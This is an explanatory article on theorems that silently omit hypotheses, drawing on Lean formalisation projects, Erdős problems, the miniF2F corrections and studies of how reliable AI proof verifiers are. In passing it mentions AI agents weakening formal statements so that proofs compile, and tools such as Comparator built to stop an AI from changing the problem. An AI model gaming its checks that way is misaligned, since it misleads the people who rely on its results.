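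Their theorem says that there is a constant K, the same for every X and F, with

threshold ≤ K · q · log ℓ

Here q is a lower bound for the threshold, and ℓ is the size of the largest minimal member of F. A member of F is minimal if removing any element gives a set that is not in F. If F is the family of graphs containing a triangle, its minimal members are single triangles, which have three edges, so ℓ = 3.

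Let F be all the non-empty subsets of a three-element set. The minimal members have one element each, so ℓ = 1 and log ℓ = 0, which makes the right-hand side zero for every K. But the random subset is non-empty with probability 1 − (1 − p)³, which equals 1/2 when p is about 0.206, so the theorem would imply that 0.206 ≤ 0.

The theorem is meant to show that q is never far below the threshold, and that is still true here. For this family q = 1/6, and the threshold is only about 1.24 times as large. The inequality fails only because the logarithm makes the right-hand side zero.

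Frankston and colleagues assume in their proofs that ℓ is "somewhat large" and say that adjusting the constants covers smaller values. They also remark that they did one step "fussily" to cover smaller ℓ. Adjusting the constants works for ℓ = 2, where the natural logarithm is about 0.69, but not for ℓ = 1, where the logarithm is zero and the constant multiplies it. Readers were unlikely to be misled, because in the main applications, such as finding a spanning tree in a random graph, ℓ grows with the size of the problem.

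The Lean version, on lean-eval's *Thresholds versus fractional expectation-thresholds*, adds the hypothesis that ℓ is at least 2 and explains why in a note. Park, one of the theorem's authors, was later more explicit when stating a related inequality in *A dimension-free comparison between expectation thresholds and fractional expectation thresholds* (2026), restricting it to "nontrivial" families and replacing a double logarithm by 1 whenever it would be smaller than 1.

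### A theorem about polynomials that fails in degree 2

The Galois group of a polynomial consists of the rearrangements of its roots that preserve every algebraic relation between them with rational coefficients. For most polynomials of degree n with integer coefficients, every rearrangement qualifies, and the group is then the full symmetric group. Bhargava (2021), in *Galois groups of random integer polynomials and van der Waerden's Conjecture*, counts the exceptions among polynomials

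xⁿ + a₁xⁿ⁻¹ + … + aₙ

whose coefficients are integers between −H and H. The theorem says that for large H there are at most a fixed multiple of Hⁿ⁻¹ exceptions. The abstract claims this "for all degrees n".

In degree 2 the exceptions are the quadratics that factor as (x − r)(x − s) with r and s integers. If the theorem covered this case, their number divided by H would stay below some fixed limit. Instead it keeps growing:

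| H | Quadratics that factor | Number divided by H |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76 | 7.6 |
| 100 | 1,173 | 11.7 |
| 1,000 | 16,168 | 16.2 |
| 10,000 | 207,435 | 20.7 |

The reason is that the constant term rs must lie between −H and H, so each nonzero r allows about 2H/|r| choices of s. Summing these over r = 1, 2, 3, … gives a multiple of H(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), and the sum in brackets grows like the logarithm of H. Kuba (2020) proves in *On the distribution of reducible polynomials* that the same extra logarithm appears when the coefficient of x² can be any nonzero integer in the range.

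Higher degrees don't have this problem. *Enumerative Galois theory for cubics and quartics* (Chow and Dietmann, 2018) gives counts in which the corresponding sum is 1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + … for degree 3 and 1 + 1/2³ + 1/3³ + … for degree 4, both of which are finite.

Specialists already knew that the conjecture was about degrees 3 and above. Chow and Dietmann state it with that condition. Bhargava's introduction also quotes an older bound by van der Waerden that has n − 2 in a denominator, so the bound is undefined for n = 2.

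The slip doesn't affect Bhargava's new argument either. That argument concerns polynomials that don't factor, and for those that do, Bhargava relies on a count by van der Waerden. In degree 2 every exception factors, so the false case comes entirely from van der Waerden's count. The Lean statement adds the hypothesis n ≥ 3.

### An exponent with nothing to act on

A Dirichlet polynomial is a sum of terms bₙ·n^(it) for n from N to 2N. In the version that Guth and Maynard, in *New large value estimates for Dirichlet polynomials*, study, no coefficient bₙ has absolute value above 1. Each n^(it) is a complex number of absolute value 1 that rotates as t changes, so the terms sometimes reinforce one another and sometimes cancel. The theorem limits how often the sum can be large. Suppose that its absolute value is at least V at R different values of t, all between 0 and T and at least 1 apart. Then

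R ≤ T^(o(1)) · (N²/V² + N^(18/5)/V⁴ + T·N^(12/5)/V⁴)

The symbol o(1) stands for an exponent that tends to zero as T grows. It may be large when T is small, which normally allows the inequality to hold there.

At T = 1 the power of T cannot increase the right-hand side, because 1 to any power is 1. With N = 1, both coefficients equal to 1, and t = 0, the sum is 1 + 1 = 2, so with V = 2 there is one large value and R = 1. The right-hand side is 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/16 = 3/8, which is less than R, so the inequality fails. If T is 1.01 instead, an exponent of 99 is enough to make the inequality hold in this example.

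Guth and Maynard state in their notation section that they interpret o(1) as T tends to infinity. A reader who follows that convention would never apply the theorem at T = 1, and its applications to prime numbers involve large T. The paper gives the convention outside the theorem, much like the conditions that the handbook of formulas gave only in its surrounding text.

### Why formal statements expose the gaps

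A Lean statement has to list its hypotheses, and "for every n" covers every n of the declared type, so whoever writes it has to decide whether n = 2 and ℓ = 1 are allowed. An ordinary reader would skip past these cases. Browning and colleagues were surprised by how much some fields leave to convention. For example, authors may not say that a function is measurable, or which meaning of "solution" they intend for a differential equation.

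Guth and Maynard's inequality divides by V, so a reader also assumes that V is not zero. But in Lean, dividing by zero gives zero, so at V = 0 the right-hand side would be zero and the inequality could fail. lean-eval's formal version of the inequality, from *New large value estimates for Dirichlet polynomials*, therefore requires N > 0 and V > 0 as well as T > 1, and a comment marks all three as necessary but not stated in the paper.

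People found two of the slips, and AI audits found the other eight, as well as the formalisers' 11 faulty files. People also wrote the statements, consulted authors and judged the AI's findings. Lean found none of the missing hypotheses. It checked that each statement was well formed, for example that every symbol had a definition and that the parts fitted together. The team released the statements with the placeholder "sorry" where the proof belongs, and Lean accepts even a false statement with that placeholder, giving only a warning.

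It is unclear how much the audits depended on having a Lean file. An AI model might have noticed the problem at ℓ = 1 just by reading the paper, but the team didn't audit the papers without the Lean files for comparison.

### What forty proofs add

Since 17 August 2026 the 50 statements have been on a public leaderboard, lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*, where anyone can submit a proof and a program checks it. By 2 October, 40 of the statements had accepted proofs. AxiomProver, from the company Axiom Math, had proved all 40, and the next best system had proved 34. Entrants chose their own computing budgets and could use human help, so the scores aren't a fair comparison of the systems.

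For those 40 theorems, the proofs rule out any missing hypothesis that would make the Lean statement false. If the team had left out ℓ ≥ 2, nobody could have proved the threshold theorem. But a proof can't show that the Lean statement matches the published one. If the team had required ℓ ≥ 100 by mistake, the theorem would have been weaker than the original but still provable. People and AI auditors have to catch such errors by comparing the two texts.

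The lack of a proof for the other ten is not evidence against them. Some theorems in the collection depend on the classification of finite simple groups. Nobody had fully formalised its proof, which is more than ten thousand pages long.

Kevin Buzzard, who leads the project, told Felix, Imperial's student newspaper, that a machine able to supply the Lean proofs from the statements would have checked the papers for errors. Those proofs would check the theorems, but they would check a paper's argument only if they followed it, and the leaderboard accepts any correct proof. Axiom Math's *Selected publications* describes how its engineers found counterexamples to an assertion used in a published proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem while they were formalising that proof. The theorem still holds because other proofs remain valid, so checking its statement alone would not have exposed the mistake.

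### A human baseline

The figure of 8 papers in 50 is only a rough guide to how often published theorems lack a hypothesis. Even if the 50 papers had been chosen at random, the true rate could plausibly be between about 8% and 29%. The sample was also far from random. The team formalised 36 of the 40 papers with the easiest rating and none of the 74 with the two hardest ratings. It covered 8 of the 13 papers in combinatorics and 2 of the 29 on partial differential equations.

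The rate for the whole journal could be higher, because theorems that need many definitions have more places for an unstated convention, and the team found conventions hard to determine in differential equations, among other areas. It could also be lower, because several of the slips concern whole numbers and finite sets, where a forgotten smallest case is especially easy to find.

The figure also doesn't measure how often AI-written theorems lack a hypothesis, since these were refereed papers by human experts. In these papers, adding a few words, such as "n ≥ 3", restores the theorem and leaves its proof essentially intact, but in the AI answers to Hairer's question, adding the missing condition on dimension removed the step the whole argument depended on. Rejecting every text with a missing hypothesis would have excluded about one in six of these *Annals* papers, so it matters whether the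 proof still works with the condition added.

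## Formal statements that omit a hypothesis

Lean checks a proof only against the formal statement, so people have to catch misformalisations. Specialists miss some, as they did in the *Annals* project.

If a missing hypothesis makes the formal statement false, nobody can prove it, and someone may find a counterexample. If the statement stays true but becomes easier, readers may mistake a proof of it for a solution to the original problem.

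### Where the errors start

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of research problems in Lean, which Google DeepMind maintains. It contains 7,559 statements, including 1,642 open problems, 2,923 solved ones and many small supporting results. The paper sorts misformalisations into three levels, according to the state of the original text. It also counts how many of each kind contributors have fixed:

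| Level | Original text | Number fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Accurate and explicit | 252 |
| Underspecified | Accurate, but lacks detail | 23 |
| Source | Does not say what its author intended | 16 |

Translation errors include leaving out a hypothesis that the text states and overlooking how Lean represents an object. In an example of the second error, a contributor defined a polynomial with odd coefficients by requiring the coefficient of every power of x to be odd. In Lean, every polynomial has a coefficient for every power, and those above its degree are zero. Zero is even, so no polynomial satisfied the definition, and any theorem about all such polynomials would have been vacuously true. The corrected definition requires odd coefficients only for powers up to the degree.

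A problem statement may leave a hypothesis to convention. Problem 58 in Ben Green's list of open problems concerns two sets of whole numbers between 1 and N, each with at least N^0.49 members. It asks whether some sum of a member of one set and a member of the other must be composite. Green's text does not state that N should be large. If N = 1 and both sets contain only the number 1, the only sum is 2, which is prime. The first Lean version included this case and was therefore false.

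At the source level, the error is in the informal problem itself. Erdős Problem 728 asked, for any positive ε and C, for whole numbers a, b and n such that a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!, with a and b greater than εn and a + b greater than n + C log n. Taken literally, the problem is easy. Let n = 1, so that log n = 0, choose any a greater than both ε and 1, and let b = a + 1. With a = 2 and b = 3, for instance, 2!·3! = 12 divides 4! = 24. The quotient is always a whole number because it is a Catalan number.

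The repaired version covers only small ε and adds an upper bound, a + b < n + C′ log n, for any C′ greater than C. The upper bound excludes n = 1, because a + b would have to be both greater than 1 and less than 1.

### Erdős Problem 978

Formalisation also changed the informal wording of Erdős Problem 978. The problem concerns an irreducible polynomial f of degree k with integer coefficients. A number is m-power-free if no prime raised to the power m divides it. For example, 24 is not 3-power-free, because 2³ = 8 divides it. The original question was whether f(n) is (k − 2)-power-free for infinitely many n.

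After several attempts to formalise it, the question gained three hypotheses:

- k is greater than 3.
- k is not a power of two.
- For every prime p, there is some n for which p^(k−2) does not divide f(n).

If k = 3, the question is whether f(n) has no prime divisors for infinitely many n, which means f(n) is 1 or −1 for those n. A cubic polynomial takes each of these values at most three times, so the answer is trivially no.

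The condition on primes excludes polynomials such as

f(n) = n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)(n + 4) + 8

The polynomial f has degree 5 and doesn't factor. The product of five consecutive whole numbers is divisible by 120, and therefore by 8, so 8 divides f(n) for every n and no value of f is 3-power-free. The other two hypotheses would not have excluded this example, because 5 is greater than 3 and is not a power of two.

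An expert would probably have excluded such cases without saying so. Formal Conjectures regularly sends such corrections back to the website that lists Erdős's problems, which also helps people who never use Lean.

### Proof attempts as a test of the statement

AI systems find many of these errors by trying to solve the problems. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof regularly tries to prove and disprove statements throughout the collection, and people then inspect the results. According to *Formal Conjectures*, they mostly find misformalisations. Contributors correct the statements, and later runs test the corrected versions.

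In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) ran another system on 236 of the problems listed as open. It settled eight, two of them only after the researchers had corrected the formal statements. It also disproved several statements that turned out to be misformalisations, including a variant of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture says that a smooth four-dimensional manifold is equivalent to the four-dimensional sphere as a smooth shape if the two are homotopy equivalent, meaning that one can be continuously deformed into the other in a certain loose sense.

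The Lean statement omitted the Hausdorff condition, which requires any two different points to have neighbourhoods that don't overlap. Textbooks usually include this condition in the definition of a manifold, so a mathematician has no reason to repeat it, but in Lean it is a separate assumption.

A one-dimensional example shows what can go wrong without the Hausdorff condition. Gluing two copies of the number line together at every negative number gives a line that forks at zero, with two different zeros. Every neighbourhood of either zero contains all the negative numbers close enough to it, so neighbourhoods of the two zeros always overlap, which the Hausdorff condition rules out. The forked line is homotopy equivalent to an ordinary line, since both can shrink to a point, but it has a different shape. Similarly, without the Hausdorff condition there are four-dimensional spaces that are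 homotopy equivalent to the sphere but have a different shape. A correction to the collection added the condition and a Lean counterexample to the old statement.

Moalla and colleagues also found a dropped assumption of a kind common in computer algebra. One formal statement used an equation that had been multiplied through by a denominator. The equation became degenerate if that denominator was zero at the starting point, so the repaired version requires the denominator to be nonzero there.

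### Why 511 repairs are not an error rate

Browning and colleagues report that on 2 October 2026, Formal Conjectures contained 3,604 formal statements and its maintainers had merged 511 fixes for misformalisations. These counts don't give the proportion of faulty statements, because one statement can need several fixes. Erdős Problem 128, for example, needed corrections in at least four separate sets of changes. The count of fixes also leaves out undiscovered errors, and people have had less time to examine recent additions.

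The result also depends on what one counts. *Formal Conjectures* reports 291 fixed misformalisations and 7,559 statements, which gives a rate of about 4%, but 2,144 of those statements are small test statements, almost all of which have proofs.

An audit of 100 statements, chosen at random from those not marked as open research problems, gives a better estimate. Reviewers found 14 that were unfaithful to the original. Seven slightly changed the meaning without making the problem easier, four were impossible to prove as stated, and three weakened the claim. The paper treats 14% as a lower bound. The rate may be higher for open problems, which have no existing proof to show that the statement is not false.

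None of these figures gives the share of statements that lack a hypothesis. The largest category of fixes, with 140 cases, includes both missing hypotheses and other faults, such as writing "for every" where the text says "there is".

### Values for undefined expressions

A function in Lean must return a value for every input of the right type, so 1/0 is defined as 0. Subtraction of natural numbers must return a natural number, so 2 − 3 is also 0. These conventions don't make Lean inconsistent, but a theorem that needs a nonzero denominator, such as (a/b)·b = a, must include b ≠ 0 as a hypothesis.

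Whether the convention exposes a missing hypothesis depends on what the formula happens to give at the exceptional value:

| Claim for every real x | At x = 0 in Lean | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| x/x = 1 | 0 = 1 | False, so the claim needs x ≠ 0 |
| x²/x = x | 0 = 0 | True without a hypothesis |
| 1/(1/x) = x | 0 = 0 | True without a hypothesis |

In ordinary mathematics, all three claims need x ≠ 0. Someone formalising x/x = 1 has to add this condition, which Mathematica drops, but can prove x²/x = x without it.

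The textbook formula for the integral of xⁿ from 1 to 2, (2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1)/(n + 1), cannot be proved in Lean for every integer n without the hypothesis n ≠ −1. At n = −1, Lean evaluates the formula as 0/0 = 0, but the integral is ln 2, or about 0.693.

Claims that something exists are riskier, because one meaningless case is enough to make them true. The equation 1/x = x has the solutions 1 and −1, but 0 is also a solution in Lean. A formal statement that the equation has a solution other than 1 and −1 would therefore be provable.

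Subtraction can have the same effect. Suppose the formal version of Problem 728 did not require a + b to be greater than n. With a = 2, b = 3 and n = 6, (a + b − n)! would be (−1)!, which is undefined. Lean would replace −1 by 0 and use 0! = 1. Since 2! · 3! = 12 divides 6! = 720, these numbers would count as a solution of the divisibility condition.

A definition can also fail at n = 0. A group has polynomial growth if, for some constants C and d, at most C·nᵈ elements lie within n steps of the identity. An early Lean definition in the collection required this for every natural number n, which in Lean includes 0. One element, the identity, lies within zero steps, but C·0ᵈ is 0 for every positive d. That leaves d = 0, which is possible because Lean takes 0⁰ to be 1, but then the bound is the constant C for every n. No infinite group could therefore have polynomial growth under this definition.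 The integers would fail, although they have only 2n + 1 elements within n steps of size 1. The correction adds the condition n > 0.

### The easier version of Erdős Problem 124

On 30 November 2025, Nguyễn (2025) reported on a Lean discussion forum, in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, that Harmonic's AI system Aristotle had proved Erdős Problem 124 in Lean without help. Within an hour, Kevin Buzzard, who leads the *Annals* project, asked for someone who knew the problem to check the formal statement. About two and a half hours later, Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, replied that Erdős had asked two versions of the question and Aristotle had solved the easier one.

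The problem asks when every sufficiently large number is a sum of distinct powers of fixed bases, such as 3, 4 and 7. The easier version also allows the zeroth power of each base, which is 1. The harder version allows only higher powers and requires that the bases have no common factor. That requirement is necessary because, for example, if every base were even, every sum would be even.

Aristotle's proof was correct, and its statement matched a question that Erdős had published in two problem collections in 1997. But Erdős and three co-authors had asked the harder question in the original 1996 paper, and Bloom thought the AI proof had no bearing on it. He suggested Erdős might have meant the harder version in 1997 and misstated it, but called this pure speculation. Bloom could identify the difference because he knew the sources, and rechecking the proof in Lean would not have revealed it.

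Omitting a single word can have the same effect. Erdős Problem 741 involves the density of a set of whole numbers, which is the limit, as N grows, of the share of numbers up to N that belong to the set. If the share has no limit, mathematicians can use its highest limiting value (the upper density) or its lowest (the lower density). Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, report that an AI agent disproved one part of the problem for exact density and proved it for upper density, while the same part was still open for lower density. A report that AI had solved it would need to specify which density was used.

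### Hypotheses that make a problem easier

The formal statement of Problem 124 also contained an unintended extra hypothesis, which was harmless because Aristotle's proof didn't use it. In other cases, the proof relies heavily on the extra hypothesis.

In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) corrected more than 300 of the formal statements in miniF2F, a set of 488 competition problems that researchers had long used to test AI provers. Sixteen statements had been impossible to prove, but many others had been easier than the original problems. Some of these included assumptions that the competition did not provide, and others restricted a claim about all real numbers to nonnegative ones.

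Restricting x to nonnegative values is the right repair for √(x²) = x, but the same restriction removes part of the question in a competition problem about all real numbers. The formal statement is still true, so a search for counterexamples won't reveal the missing cases.

The effect on scores was large. In one test, one AI system translated the original problems into Lean and another tried to prove the translations. Lean accepted proofs for 77.5% of the problems, but the score fell to 49.2% when Ospanov and colleagues gave no credit for statements that made the problem much too easy. On a corrected version of the set, part of miniF2F-v2, the scores were 74.2% and 69.7%. These 2025 systems are far behind current ones, but a better prover would not close a gap caused by the statements.

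### Remedies and their limits

Trying to disprove a statement can expose a missing hypothesis, as it did for the Poincaré variant, but only if the statement is false. If the statement is true but too easy, trying to prove it can reveal the problem, provided a person asks why the proof was so short. If both attempts fail, the statement may still be wrong. It could be false only in a case the system didn't check, or it could be difficult but different from the original.

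Testing special cases takes less work, but it covers only the cases that someone thinks to try. Contributors to Formal Conjectures add small theorems that check whether a new definition behaves as expected. A test that x + 1 has odd coefficients would have exposed the definition of such polynomials as impossible to satisfy, and a test that the integers have polynomial growth would have exposed the error at n = 0.

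Translating the Lean statement back into words lets people who don't know Lean compare it with the original. If a language model also does the comparison, the result can be misleading. Ospanov and colleagues used such an automated judge on translations by a system called Herald, and had people review them too. These are the shares of miniF2F test problems for which each accepted a translation:

| Attempts allowed per problem | Automated judge | Human reviewers |
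|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.6% | 55.3% |
| 128 | 97.5% | 62.7% |

The judge was slightly stricter than people when the system had one attempt per problem, but with 128 attempts it accepted a translation for nearly every problem. This is probably because a system with many attempts needs only one wrong acceptance. The judge is therefore much less reliable at filtering repeated attempts than its results on single attempts suggest.

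*LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for formalising whole papers in which a separate AI agent compares three versions of each main theorem: the target statement that people supplied, a prose version stored with the code, and the Lean statement. The agent can't edit any of them, and the main work of proving starts only after it finds no mismatch. This is meant to avoid proving "a valid but wrong theorem". But if the target statement itself lacks a hypothesis, all three versions can agree and still be wrong.

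Reviewers also raise false alarms. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a project to formalise a theorem from quantum complexity theory in Lean. Anyone who suspected a mismatch with the source paper had to file a note, a rule meant to stop AI agents from weakening a Lean statement just to make the code compile. Of the 25 notes reported, nine were false alarms, three led to corrections of formal theorem statements, and thirteen led to repairs elsewhere in the formalisation.

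It also helps if someone other than the solver writes the statement in advance. The Jacobian conjecture was in Formal Conjectures before Claude Fable 5 found its counterexample, so the formal proof had to address a statement that nobody had adapted to fit the result. FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 open conjectures for testing AI, applies the same principle. It takes 50 of its statements from Formal Conjectures, and Bloom reviewed the other 18. A program called Comparator then accepts a proof only if its statement and every definition the statement depends on are identical to the trusted version. This stops an AI system from changing the problem, but if the trusted version lacks a hypothesis, Comparator requires the submitted statement to omit it too.

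## One faulty derivation put through every check

A short derivation with a missing condition at every step allows a direct comparison of the checks. The task is to find the area under √(a²)·xⁿ between x = 0 and x = 1, where a and n can be any real numbers. For negative n, xⁿ grows without limit near 0, so the calculation starts at a number c between 0 and 1 and then moves c towards 0:

1. Replace √(a²) by a.
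2. Integrate xⁿ from c to 1, which gives (1 − cⁿ⁺¹)/(n + 1).
3. Let c tend to 0, so that cⁿ⁺¹ vanishes.

The answer is a/(n + 1). For a = 6 and n = 2 it gives 2, which is correct.

Replacing √(a²) by a requires a ≥ 0. The integration formula requires n ≠ −1, because at n = −1 the integral is −ln c. The limit requires n > −1; for n = −2, for example, cⁿ⁺¹ is 1/c, which grows as c shrinks. The correct area is |a|/(n + 1) if n > −1. If n ≤ −1, the area is infinite unless a = 0, in which case it is 0.

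### Testing with numbers

Suppose a tester draws a and n at random between −2 and 2. Half the values of a and three quarters of the values of n satisfy the conditions, so the final formula is right on 3/8 of the square. Ten draws all miss the fault with probability (3/8)¹⁰, or about 0.00005. The result is very different if the tester chooses another range or tests a single step:

| What the tester checks | Share of draws that fail | Chance that ten draws miss the fault |
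|---|---|---|
| Final formula, a and n between −2 and 2 | 5/8 | 0.005% |
| Final formula, positive a and n only | 0 | 100% |
| √(a²) = a, a between −2 and 2 | 1/2 | 0.1% |
| Integration from c to 1, n between −2 and 2 | 0 | 100% |
| Limit as c tends to 0, n between −2 and 2 | 1/4 | 5.6% |

If a tester draws only positive values, more draws don't help, because the tester is making the same assumption as the derivation. More draws don't help with the integration step either, because a random n is almost never exactly −1. Testing each integer from −2 to 2 would cover that case.

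These figures assume that the test program can detect an infinite area. If it discards every draw for which it can't compute the area, only draws with a < 0 and n > −1 reveal a fault. The probability that ten draws all miss it is then (5/8)¹⁰, or 0.9%. The tester would probably correct the formula to |a|/(n + 1), which passes every remaining test but still lacks the condition n > −1.

Checking the sign of the answer isn't reliable either. For a = 1 and n = −2, the formula gives −1, which can't be the area under a positive curve. For a = −1 and n = −2, two mistakes cancel and the formula gives 1, which looks plausible, but the true area is infinite.

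### Recording the conditions

A system that tracks assumptions attaches a guard to each step: a ≥ 0 for the square root, n ≠ −1 for the integral and n > −1 for the limit. Because n > −1 already excludes n = −1, the system can simplify the list and return

a/(n + 1), provided that a ≥ 0 and n > −1

If one rule fails to supply its guard, the effect depends on which one it is:

| Rule without its guard | Conditions in the output | A false result that the output allows |
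|---|---|---|
| Square root | n > −1 | −1 for a = −1, n = 0, where the area is 1 |
| Integration | a ≥ 0 and n > −1 | None |
| Limit | a ≥ 0 and n ≠ −1 | −1 for a = 1, n = −2, where the area is infinite |

The missing integration guard is harmless here only because the limit needs a stricter condition. Another calculation that used the formula for the area from c to 1 would fail at n = −1 with no warning. The other two omissions produce an answer with some of the conditions it needs but not all. A user may trust such an answer more than one with no conditions, because the system appears to have handled them.

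Tracking also relies on what the user declares. If the user has declared that a is positive, replacing √(a²) by a is correct and needs no guard. A user who declares this out of habit, in a problem where a can be negative, will get an answer with no sign of the mistake.

### Proving the formula in Lean

The formal version without conditions states that for all real a and n, √(a²) times the integral of xⁿ from 0 to 1 equals a/(n + 1). This is false when a = −1 and n = 0, because the left side is 1 and the right side is −1. The person formalising the result must therefore add hypotheses.

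The correct assumptions are a ≥ 0 and n > −1, but Lean also accepts a proof with a ≥ 0 and n ≥ −1. The proof has two cases. For n > −1, the power rule in Mathlib's *Integration of specific interval integrals* gives (1ⁿ⁺¹ − 0ⁿ⁺¹)/(n + 1). Mathlib defines 0 to any nonzero power as 0, so this equals 1/(n + 1), and multiplying by a gives the formula.

For n = −1, both sides are 0 by convention. According to Mathlib's *Integrability of Special Functions*, the function xˢ is integrable between 0 and a positive number only if s > −1, so 1/x is not. A theorem in Mathlib's *Integral over an interval* gives the integral of a non-integrable function as 0. The right side is a/0, which Lean also defines as 0. With a = 1, the two sides compare with the true area as follows:

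| n | Left side in Lean | Right side in Lean | True area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | Infinite |
| −2 | 0 | −1 | Infinite |

Lean therefore exposes the missing condition for n < −1 but not for n = −1. Someone who adds hypotheses only until a proof succeeds could stop at n ≥ −1, which wrongly includes n = −1. An automated prover would not flag the error, because the proof for that case validly ends in 0 = 0.

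A formaliser can close this gap by copying the hypotheses of Mathlib's power rule, which requires either n > −1, or n ≠ −1 and an interval that doesn't contain 0. These are the conditions that the derivation lost. A reader can also check how the proof handles n = −1. A separate case that relies on the function not being integrable is a warning.

Formalising the steps separately also exposes the missing condition, n ≠ −1. The area from c to 1 leaves out x = 0, so Lean requires the condition for that step, as it does for the integral from 1 to 2 in the previous section. Stating the last step as a limit exposes it too, because the integral of 1/x from c to 1 is ln(1/c). This grows without bound as c tends to 0, so it can't tend to 0.

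A formal statement can also require the integral to exist. In *Definite integrals, II*, Paulson (2025) uses the proof assistant Isabelle to state a lemma with two parts: 1/√(1 − x²) is integrable from −1 to 1, and its integral is π. Paulson notes that for another type of integral, a single relation called has_integral expresses both parts. At n = −1, no number could satisfy such a relation for the area in the derivation.

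Mathlib's developers sometimes use the convention on purpose. Kudryashov (2021), in *not integrable*, wanted to prove that the integral of (z − w)ⁿ around a circle is 0 whenever n ≠ −1. For negative n, the integral may not exist if the circle passes through w, but Lean then gives it the value 0, so the lemma needs no condition on w. The proof must still show that the function is not integrable in those cases, and Kudryashov thought Mathlib had no theorems of that kind at the time. Mathlib's *Non-integrable functions* now includes one for 1/x. The shorter lemma is convenient for people who know the convention, but anyone who reads it as ordinary mathematics will believe that some nonexistent integrals equal 0.

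### What an AI reviewer has to ask

A reviewer should start with the original problem. If a is a length and n counts something, then a ≥ 0 and n ≥ 0, and the derivation is correct as written. If a and n can be any real numbers, each step needs its own question:

- **Square root:** Can a be negative? At a = −1, √(a²) is 1.
- **Integration:** Which n makes the denominator zero, and what is the integral there?
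- **Limit:** Does cⁿ⁺¹ shrink for every allowed n? At n = −2 it grows.

The reviewer must then check that the final answer states the conditions. Noticing them halfway through the derivation is not enough if the last line is only a/(n + 1).

*QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) builds similar questions into a system that writes and reviews proofs of research problems. Its AI verifier compares the original problem word by word with the claim the proof establishes. The proof must also list every condition of a cited theorem as a separate subgoal. If the writer cited the power rule as a theorem, the proof would have to list n ≠ −1. Few people would cite a theorem for √(a²) = a, so the verifier would have to catch that mistake in its later line-by-line check.

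With GPT-5.5 as the verifier, QED accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts agreed that all 17 were correct. This is encouraging, but with only 17 cases, as many as 16% of the proofs it accepts could plausibly be wrong. The count also doesn't show how many correct proofs the verifier rejected. The five research projects that QED solved cost between about $50 and $1,000 each, including finding the proofs.

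A larger test gave less reassuring results. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had experts and then models assess 888 AI-written proofs. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73% of the invalid proofs, and Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 38%. The figures fell to 55% and 35% when the model's explanation also had to agree with the experts'.

Kong and colleagues call unsupported premises and misapplied theorems "assumption errors". These accounted for 12 of the 94 failed proofs that GPT-5.5 wrote, but only 1 of the 112 invalid proofs that it wrongly accepted. GPT-5.5 may be good at spotting such errors, or the proofs it reviewed may have contained few of them. Some dropped assumptions may also have been counted as reasoning errors, which made up 74 of the 112. For instance, Kong and colleagues would count "√(a²) = a for every real a" as a reasoning error because it is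 a false mathematical claim.

GPT-5.5 also rejected 95 valid proofs, nearly all because it was too strict. It often treated conventional omissions as serious errors. A reviewer told to look for missing conditions could make this mistake even more often, for example by objecting to √(a²) = a when a is obviously a length.

### When the reviewer shares the author's assumption

Textbook exercises often use letters for positive numbers. A model that has picked up this habit may write √(a²) = a and then approve that step when reviewing the derivation. An and colleagues saw the general problem in early versions of QED, where the same model wrote and checked proofs in separate calls and often missed subtle flaws in its own work. But GPT-5.5 also wrote the 214 candidates in their later test, so a detailed checklist may help even without a change of model.

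In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied the problem across 37 models and nine sets of tasks, including mathematics. Strong models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it came from themselves or a related model. Even when the models were unrelated, the more a solver's answers resembled the verifier's own, the more often the verifier accepted wrong ones. Using a verifier from a different model family gave the largest improvement.

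Newer evidence suggests that using another company's model may not be enough to get an independent check. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By one estimate, the three provided as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Errors were about as strongly correlated between models from different companies as between Google's Gemini models.

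*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in multiple-choice tests. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

Adding reviewers therefore helps less than one might expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the best single judge outperformed the whole panel. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, shows mathematically that a shared blind spot limits reliability. Suppose that half of all derivations are correct, and that every reviewer accepts all the correct ones and the same tenth of the faulty ones. However many reviewers must agree, at least 1 in 11 accepted derivations will be faulty.

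None of these studies measured how often reviewers overlook the same missing condition in a proof. The nearest example is the coin-toss problem in First Proof's June round, where two systems using closely related models relied on the same kind of unproved lemma.

Han advises changing the model family or the source of evidence instead of adding similar reviewers. For this derivation, a calculator is a very different source. A reviewer that has to evaluate the original expression and the final formula at a = −1 and n = 0 will get 1 and −1, whatever it assumes about a. But the test has to specify a negative value of a, because a reviewer that assumes a is positive may not choose one.

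The other checks can also depend on the author's assumption. A formaliser who thinks of n as a counting number may declare it a natural number in Lean. Mathlib's power rule for natural numbers has no conditions, so the proof is easy, but the theorem doesn't cover n = −1 or n = −1/2. A checker working from the original problem, without seeing the derivation, is less likely to repeat the assumption.

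### What a passed check means

The table compares how the checks perform on two kinds of condition, one that fails over a whole region and one that fails at a single value. None of the checks reliably finds a condition that the checker also takes for granted.

| Check | Missing a ≥ 0 | Missing n ≠ −1 | Cost | What a user can believe after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random test values | Usually found if the range includes negative a | Almost never found | Seconds of computing | After ten passes, failures probably cover less than 26% of the sampled range |
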